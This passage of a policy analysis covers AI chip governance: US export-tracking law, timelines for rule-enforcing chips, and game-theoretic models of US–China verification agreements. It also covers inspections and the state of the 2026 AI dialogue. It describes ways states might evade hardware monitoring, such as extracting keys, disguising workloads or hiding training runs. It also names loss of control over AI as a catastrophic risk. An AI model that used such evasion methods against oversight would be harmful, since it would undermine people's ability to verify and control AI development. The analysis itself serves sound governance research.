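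Foster's party will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. These majorities fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so he would need either the president's support or many Republican votes. The Chip Security Act has attracted Republican votes partly because it leaves out the kill switch that a licensing bill would nearly require.

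### How long replacement would take

Chips with a built-in guarantee processor would spread slowly even if manufacturers started immediately. Petrie and Aarne estimate that getting the processor into new designs would take one to four years, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, so a project starting in January 2027 would finish between September 2030 and November 2034.

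Owners do not have to scrap their old chips for this to happen. Suppose the world's AI computing power doubles every year and all the growth comes from new, rule-enforcing chips. The old chips would then provide half of the total after one year, an eighth after three years and a tenth after about 3.3 years. (The doubling rate is invented.)

But old chips can still provide a large amount of computing power even as their share of the total shrinks. Apart from those that fail, the 20.2 million frontier chips that Epoch AI counted could do as much work in 2034 as today. A cluster of 10,000, about 0.05 percent of that stock, is enough for a training run of 10^25 FLOP in a month. Replacement would therefore put a state that relied on old chips at a disadvantage against rivals with newer ones, but it would not enforce a fixed limit on training runs. To enforce one, governments would have to register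 the old chips, modify them or take them out of service.

Adding a component or new firmware to existing chips would avoid the wait for new chips to replace them. The table compares the two routes, using Petrie and Aarne's estimates.

| Route | Development | Displacing older chips | Finished, if work starts in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor built into new chips | 1–4 years | 2.7–3.9 years | September 2030 to November 2034 |
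| Retrofit or firmware | 2–4 years | Not needed | January 2029 to January 2031, plus installation |

Retrofits could save 1.7 years in the fastest case and 3.9 years in the slowest, minus the time technicians need to install them. If installation took a year, the savings would fall to 0.7 and 2.9 years. Retrofits would also give weaker protection than mechanisms built into the processors.

Whether any of these dates is early enough depends on which AI forecast is right, and the forecasts differ by decades. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it meets that date, the location checks in the Chip Security Act could be in place two months before, but even the fastest retrofit would arrive about ten months after. Experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in spring 2026 gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives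 this century. That would leave time to replace the world's chips and then correct the mistakes in the first generation.

Since nobody knows which forecast is right, it makes sense to start the slow work of redesigning chips now and deploy firmware checks in the meantime. If chipmakers waited to start until Commerce issued its optional second requirement in January 2031, by the same arithmetic they would finish between September 2034 and November 2038.

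### Chips outside US control

The Chip Security Act applies to chips that US export law can reach, but Chinese companies increasingly make their own. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to produce about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. Huawei's chips are slower than Nvidia's best, but if each 910C had 80 percent of the speed assumed for each chip in the 10,000-chip cluster, 12,500 of them could complete a 10^25 FLOP run in a month, and 600,000 could complete 48 such runs at once.

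No US regulator can order Huawei to add location checks or a guarantee processor to its chips. Those chips would have the mechanisms only if the Chinese government required them. It might do so as part of an agreement, but an American export law gives it no reason to. Strict tracking might also lead some foreign buyers to choose Chinese chips, which is why Commerce would have to assess foreign competition every year.

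The mechanism is meant to detect only illegal diversion, so it does not address lawful exports to China. Lau and colleagues report that, according to licensing records, Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of the H200, the most advanced chip it was allowed to sell there. If such sales resumed, a tracked chip could be in Beijing legally.

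### Who pays for proven software

A supplier pays for a proof, but most of the losses it prevents would fall on customers. Suppose proving a component costs $200,000, and an unproved version has a 2 percent chance each year of a flaw that costs customers $5 million. The expected loss is $100,000 a year, so after two years the proof would have saved society as much as it cost. But if the supplier's contracts leave it responsible for only 5 percent of the losses, it saves $5,000 a year and needs 40 years to recover the cost.

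Cheaper proofs can solve part of this problem without a change in the law. If AI provers cut the cost to $20,000, the same supplier would break even in four years. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's verification of xv6 suggests reductions of this size are realistic for small systems, although experts' time now makes up much of the remaining cost.

Liability law can give manufacturers a financial reason to verify their software. A new European Union directive, which applies to products sold from December 9, 2026, treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for certain kinds of harm even without negligence. Only individuals can claim compensation under it, so a hospital could not recover its losses when ransomware shut down its systems. The directive also exempts open-source software that people develop outside a business. This protects volunteers from ruinous claims, but it means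 liability will not lead to funding for proofs of the small projects that much other software depends on.

Governments could also promote formal verification through their own purchasing. Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products, already reserves its highest level for products with a formally verified design, though few reach it. If a contract asked only for "formally verified" software, a vendor could easily satisfy it with an empty specification, which is what Vempaty and colleagues found in most of the Dafny programs they examined. Buyers should name the component and the property they want proved, and ask for the proof's assumptions, a list of the unproved code, and results of tests against independent software. They can then rerun the proof, which costs much less than repeating a conventional security audit.

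Public agencies, including DARPA and ARIA, have paid for much of the research. DARPA followed the HACMS trials with PROVERS, which supports tools for engineers without specialist training in proof. Research grants usually end with a demonstration, but a proof in a real product needs repairs whenever the code changes, as the xv6 proofs did.

Public money is probably best spent on proving correct the shared components that no single company has enough reason to prove, such as cryptographic libraries and the code that reads common file formats. Once someone has proved a component correct, every user can install it at almost no extra cost. A fund would have to pay for the original proof, for maintenance, and for persuading suppliers to adopt the result.

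### Conditions for adoption

The table gives the position on December 4, 2026.

| Condition | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both US parties support tracking exported chips | Met | The House committee voted 42–0, and leaders of both chambers agreed to include the bill |
| US law requires it | Partly met | Congress has still to vote on the final defense package |
| A usable location check exists for current chips | Partly met | It worked on cooperative owners' H100s, but not yet against cheating owners |
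| The largest chipmaker cooperates | Partly met | Nvidia's requirement covers only some foreign customers, and the company has disclosed no penalties |
| The law can require chips to enforce licenses or training rules | Unmet | Foster plans to introduce his licensing bill in 2027 |
| Manufacturers are producing chips with guarantee processors | Unmet | Engineers have not yet built a complete working prototype |
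| Authorities have a plan for the installed base | Unmet | The proposed register of exported chips is optional and leaves out chips in the United States |
| The rules reach chips made outside US control | Unmet | China would have to impose them on Huawei itself |
| Public agencies fund research on proven software | Met | DARPA and ARIA both do so |
| Buyers or courts reward suppliers for proofs | Partly met | The EU directive raises the cost of some flaws, but few contracts ask for proofs |

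## Making an agreement between rival states hold

Rules that covered Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's would need China's consent, and the agreement would hold only while both China and the United States preferred complying to cheating. By late 2026 the two governments had begun to talk about AI but had not announced any commitment that an inspector could check.

### When cheating pays

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, analyze the problem as a game between two states or blocs. Each side either keeps the agreement or secretly breaks it. When one side discovers a violation, it abandons the agreement too, and both race to build the most powerful AI. The outcome depends on four quantities:

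- Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side, because the balance of power stays roughly as it is and both avoid the major dangers.
- Winning the race is worth W.
- The race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a great-power war or loss of control over AI, with probability c. Catastrophe is worth 0, and so is losing the race.
- If there is no catastrophe, the side that cheated first wins with probability p.

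Cheating first is then worth W × (1 − c) × p, and the agreement is stable as long as this is less than 1. Detection matters because p rises the longer a violation stays hidden. If the other side notices immediately, neither side has much of a head start and p is close to one half.

Aarne and Petrie assume that W is at most 1.5 and c is at least 10 percent. At those limits, the agreement holds if p is below 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or about 74 percent. Their main text rounds this up to 75 percent, where cheating would be slightly better than complying, because 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.75 is 1.0125. The same passage says that winning is worth *at least* 1.5 times as much as the agreement, but it should say *at most*, as the appendix does. Nobody could estimate p to within a percentage point anyway, but these values leave no margin for error.

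The appendix also contains a more serious mistake. It states that nobody gains by cheating if c exceeds 1/W, whatever p is, but the correct limit is 1 − 1/W. The two are equal when W is 2, but the published limit is too low when W is larger. If W is 3, a 40 percent risk of catastrophe would deter everyone under the published rule, yet a cheater with a 90 percent chance of winning could expect 3 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 1.62.

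The next table shows how much time inspectors have. It assumes that the cheater's chance of winning starts at 50 percent and rises by two percentage points with each month of secrecy, which is an invented rate.

| Value of winning (W) | Risk of catastrophe (c) | The agreement holds if p is below | Longest tolerable delay before detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% | 12 months |
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% | 10 months |
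| 2 | 10% | 56% | Under 3 months |
| 2 | 33% | 75% | 12 months |
| 3 | 10% | 37% | None |

The time available for detection depends heavily on how much a government wants to win. Raising W from 1.5 to 2 cuts it from a year to less than three months. Both governments have to prefer the agreement, so detection must be fast enough for the one that wants to win more.

These numbers also determine which of Jervis's games the two states are playing. With W at 1.5 and fast detection, they are in a Stag Hunt, where neither wants to cheat unless it fears the other will. With W at 2 and p at 60 percent, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because cheating is worth 1.08 but an open race from an even start would give each side only 0.9. With W at 3, an open race is worth 1.35 to each, so neither would want an agreement.

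Fear can break an agreement even in the Stag Hunt. Suppose W is 1.5, c is 10 percent and p is 65 percent. Whoever cheats first can expect 0.88, and the other side 0.47. A government then does better by cheating first if it sees more than a 23 percent chance that its rival is about to cheat. If faster detection lowers p to 55 percent, that threshold rises to 66 percent. Good monitoring therefore makes cheating less profitable and false rumors less dangerous.

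The model's inputs are uncertain. Aarne and Petrie base the 10 percent partly on a survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5 percent. They argue that the risk would be higher in an uncoordinated race, which could also lead to war. But the game depends on what political leaders believe. In September, President Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That suggests he has a low estimate of c, places a high value on W, or both.

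Treating defeat as no better than catastrophe also makes the agreement look more stable than it is. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a state would probably rather lose to human rivals than have AI destroy it. If defeat were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit on p would fall from 74 to 68 percent.

### Verification alone or enforced rules

An agreement could rely on chips that only report what they compute, or on chips that also refuse prohibited computations. Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on verification alone would probably be more stable, although enforcement looks safer because it would prevent governments from simply withdrawing.

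Their reason is that the victim of a violation can respond faster if the agreement only verifies compliance. If the United States caught China cheating under such an agreement, it could resume its own training at once. Under enforced rules, American chips would stay restricted while engineers looked for a way to unlock them. At the invented rate above, a cheater caught after one month would have a 52 percent chance of winning if its rival responded immediately, and a 76 percent chance if the rival needed another year to unlock its chips. The second figure is over the limit even when W is 1.5.

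A cheating state with a vote on the rules could make this worse. It might use a software flaw to free all its own chips from the rules, then refuse to sign any change that would free everyone else's. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility alone could make enforced rules unacceptable to important states.

Verification alone has a different weakness because it would leave both sides with large numbers of unrestricted chips. If the agreement collapsed, they could immediately begin the most dangerous kinds of training. In the model, this danger raises c, which makes collapse less likely, though it would be much more harmful if it happened.

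Enforced rules would be the better choice if a few hours of prohibited computing could win the race, because detection would come too late to help. Aarne and Petrie consider such a quick win implausible at present. Enforcement would also be valuable if the states faced a Prisoner's Dilemma.

One proposed compromise is for chips to block a few especially dangerous kinds of training and for owners to share verified safety tests for other powerful models. It makes sense to begin with verification and add enforcement after independent teams have tried hard to break the hardware. Until then, one undiscovered flaw could do more harm under enforced rules than under verification alone.

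### Who controls the rules

In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, a small group of major states or blocs, called approvers, must all sign every rule change. Each version of the rules also expires after a set time.

The veto protects each approver from rules aimed at it. Without it, a majority might slow down a type of chip that only one country uses. But any approver can block a new restriction, so the government most willing to take risks effectively decides how strict the rules are. Adding more approvers strengthens the protection against abuse but slows agreement on new dangers.

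A veto over renewals would be much more dangerous, since one approver could threaten to let the current version expire, shutting down everyone's chips, unless the others made concessions. The basic design therefore lets approvers extend the existing rules without unanimous approval.

- If one signature is enough for an extension, nobody can hold the system hostage. But a government could publicly sign a stricter rule and secretly extend the old one for a hidden data center.
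- If an extension takes two signatures, secret extensions are harder to arrange, but two approvers could threaten the third.

One possible remedy is to keep each approver's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and would not sign two conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to future research.

Another option is a ratchet, which allows rules to become looser but never stricter. The first version would ban almost all large computations, and later versions would add exceptions as people learned which ones were safe. Owners would have no reason to fear updates and could ignore any they disliked, but this also means nobody could force them to install a security fix.

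A state that makes its own chips can still leave the agreement by producing chips without the guarantee processor. Aarne and Petrie expect such an exit to be gradual enough for others to react, but that depends on the size of the prohibited run. At its planned 2026 output of about 600,000 chips, Huawei would need about eight days to make the 12,500 required for a run of 10^25 FLOP in a month. Most of the warning would have to come while the state redesigned its chips and changed production, so inspectors in chip factories could give earlier notice than inspectors in data centers. No state currently has the whole supply chain for frontier chips, and governments could keep it divided.

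The same tools could help a government spy on its citizens or coerce a weaker country. Aarne and Petrie argue that verification adds little to this power because owners always know what they are proving and can refuse. This protects states better than companies, since a government could make proof a condition of doing business. A cloud provider's customers also might never learn what the provider had agreed to show.

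Operating licenses carry a greater risk because the issuer can shut down a particular user's chips. The hardware could accept a license from any one of several major states, so a chip would stop only if all of them refused. This would help a small country that had offended one of them, but not a country they all wanted to pressure. Aarne and Petrie also recommend limiting enforcement to specialized AI chips, not personal devices.

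### Inspections, seals and disputed evidence

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit some suspicious sites. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that Nikita Khrushchev had offered three inspections a year while Washington wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the one category that required intrusive inspection.

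Neither three nor seven inspections a year would have provided certainty. Suppose, with invented figures, that one of 50 suspicious tremors in a year was a secret test and that inspectors chose sites at random. Three visits would have a 6 percent chance of finding the test, and seven would have a 14 percent chance. If ten of 60 tremors were secret tests, three visits would have a 43 percent chance of finding at least one, and seven would have a 74 percent chance. Inspections would therefore have been much better at exposing a testing program than at exposing a single test. Daley points out that both numbers of inspections were political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept, not technical calculations.

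The Soviet Union also had a practical reason for its reluctance, since inspectors could spy. Daley draws on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because of this conflict between transparency and security. He adds that AI makes the conflict harder to resolve. Better analysis lets inspectors find more violations in the same records but also infer more secrets, which gives the records' owner a reason to hand over less.

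Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors confirmed the destruction of nearly 2,700 missiles and monitored one missile plant in each country for 13 years. The inspections ended in 2001. When the United States accused Russia in 2014 of violating the treaty, it relied on intelligence that it was reluctant to publish. Russia denied the accusation, and the United States withdrew in 2019. Without inspections, the two governments had no shared way to settle the dispute.

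Seals like those used on nuclear material can cover the time between visits, but only for equipment that inspectors have already found.

Daley describes an agreement that would apply these methods to AI. Each country would declare in advance any training run above a set size. A joint technical body would compare the declarations with chip inventories and records of chip use, and could request access when they did not match. The two governments would also agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what would follow. Otherwise, one government could resume racing over 300 unresponsive chips that the other considered an accounting error.

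This agreement would let development continue and give each side warning of what the other was doing. Daley thinks it is most plausible when neither side expects a temporary lead to last. A government that hoped for a permanent lead would have little reason to join, because warning its rival would shrink that lead.

### US–China talks in late 2026

The current talks began with a May 2026 summit in Beijing. China announced an AI safety dialogue as one of the results, but Washington at first issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first round took place in September as part of the two countries' trade negotiations.

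After President Xi Jinping visited Washington that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet again by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) called it simply a dialogue on artificial intelligence. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but according to *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026), no public statement explained who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

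Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the US side of the talks, said on November 10 that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the following week, he said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. China's account of the meeting mentioned human control of AI but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the next round of the dialogue was due on November 27.

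A communication channel between the United States and China can close just when they need it. UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda* reports that military talks on safety at sea stopped in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. They resumed 20 months later. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes adapting the format of those talks for AI, with groups of technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity experts. Such a channel would be more useful if both governments promised to keep it open during other disputes.

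Researchers are working on more ambitious arrangements. On November 24, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers. It discusses how to use oversight, proofs and infrastructure to turn broad goals into claims that inspectors can check. The researchers describe the mechanisms as varying in maturity and call for more research and testing. The paper shows that researchers in both countries can discuss verification in detail, but it does not commit either government.

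Leading figures from the major AI developers have also asked for help with verification. Their July 28 request, "Pacing the Frontier", asked the US government to support tools for deliberately controlling the speed of automated AI development, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. The newsletter article *America First* questions whether the United States needs China's agreement to slow down, since it considers American companies the only ones able to build frontier models. The United States could slow down alone without foreign inspectors, but only until it had used up its lead.

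Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, doubt that China would accept an agreement that kept it permanently in second place. They argue that the United States should be ready to threaten to restrict trade to get a mutual deal. If the threat also applied to cheating, it could turn the Prisoner's Dilemma in the model into a Stag Hunt. With W at 2 and p at 60 percent, cheating is worth 1.08, so a trade penalty worth 0.1 would make it unattractive.

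China can apply trade pressure too. In November, the United States imposed new chip restrictions, and China warned of countermeasures. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports that China then extended a pause on its own export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers need for chips and military equipment. It could end that pause later. The AI dialogue is part of the trade negotiations, so a trade fight could also interrupt the talks that the threat was supposed to advance.

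The Carnegie Endowment (2026) makes a more modest case for sharing safety tests and safeguards. It notes that China already requires developers to register and test models. Sharing could begin without mutual inspections, because each country would use the tests under its own laws.

### What could start within months

Several verification steps need permission and staff more than new chips. The table's times for the first four steps are rough judgments based on the equipment each would need. The other times follow Petrie and Aarne's estimates.

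| Step | When it could start | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring chips, data centers and large training runs | Months | It misses anything the owner leaves out |
| Inspecting sites and asking randomly chosen chips to sign a challenge | Months, for chips with suitable keys | It covers only known sites, and an owner may have extracted the keys |
| Measuring power at declared sites | Months | Owners can disguise work or do it more efficiently |
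| Recording how much data enters and leaves a site | Months | Volume alone does not identify the work |
| Using retrofits or firmware to check and license computations | 2–4 years, plus installation | A state could probably defeat them |
| Replacing old chips with ones that enforce rules | About 4–8 years | Older chips and hidden flaws remain |

Fingerprinting the contents of network traffic falls between these groups. It can be done without new AI chips but requires the gateway that Cankaya and colleagues have so far tested only in simulation.

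Inspectors could also learn a lot from staff. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors work alongside data-center and laboratory employees, question them and examine the equipment, as inspectors do at banks and nuclear power plants. Many employees would then have to lie consistently to keep a large run secret. But a state could punish anyone who told the truth, so interviews are more convincing when physical evidence supports them.

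A bilateral agreement would also need help from other countries. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented foreign data centers by the end of 2027, and another 7 percent from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times. The November restrictions may reduce both shares. But if the forecast were right, declarations covering only sites inside China would miss more than a third of the total.

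Combining methods exposes cheating sooner. Suppose inspections, power monitoring and intelligence each have a 20 percent chance per month of exposing a hidden run. One method alone would take five months on average, which at the invented rate gives the cheater a 60 percent chance of winning. If the three fail independently, together they have a 49 percent chance each month and take about two months on average, which lowers the cheater's chance of winning to 54 percent. When W is 2 and the limit is 56 percent, the agreement would fail with one method and hold with all three.

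In practice the methods could fail together. A run in an undeclared building would escape both the inspectors and the power meters, leaving only intelligence agencies to find it. Aarne and Petrie expect those agencies to look for secret sites and report them to the international body, much as they do with nuclear programs. The agencies would have to decide how much of their evidence to reveal, since other states may not believe an accusation they can't check.

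Chips can also disappear from a declared site. A government might claim that it had lost 10,000 in an accident when it had moved them. If the chips needed licenses, the issuer could refuse to renew those for the missing chips. Without licensing, the other side would have to accept the explanation, demand more access or treat the loss as a violation.

### Restraint or a frozen lead

An agreement like this would produce mutual restraint rather than defense dominance, because it would not make any computer harder to attack.

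The terms would determine whether it also froze one side's lead. Suppose the United States had an 80 percent chance of winning an open race, with W at 1.5 and c at 10 percent. Racing would be worth 1.08 to the United States and 0.27 to China. The United States would reject an equal agreement worth 1 to each, but if China made concessions worth 0.1, the agreement would be worth 1.1 to the United States and 0.9 to China, and both would prefer it to racing. If the concessions meant accepting permanent inferiority, China might value the agreement at far less than 0.9 and prefer to race.

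Aarne and Petrie describe two kinds of guarantee that reflect these opposing interests. A balance-of-power guarantee would keep any state from getting too far ahead, which would require a sacrifice from the leader. A sovereignty guarantee would let the leader continue if it could prove that its AI would not threaten others, for example by undermining their nuclear deterrents. Inspectors would have to monitor the leader's entire research system to verify that promise over the long term. By the time an unforeseen weapon appeared, the lagging state might be too weak to object. It therefore has a reason to demand a balance of power early, while it still has military and economic leverage.

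A pause on all frontier training would preserve the leader's advantage in models. An equal limit on the size of training runs would let the other side catch up to that limit, although the country with more chips could still run more models and experiments. The advance-warning agreement that Daley describes would be the easiest of the three to start with existing hardware. It would reduce surprise but let the leader keep increasing its advantage.
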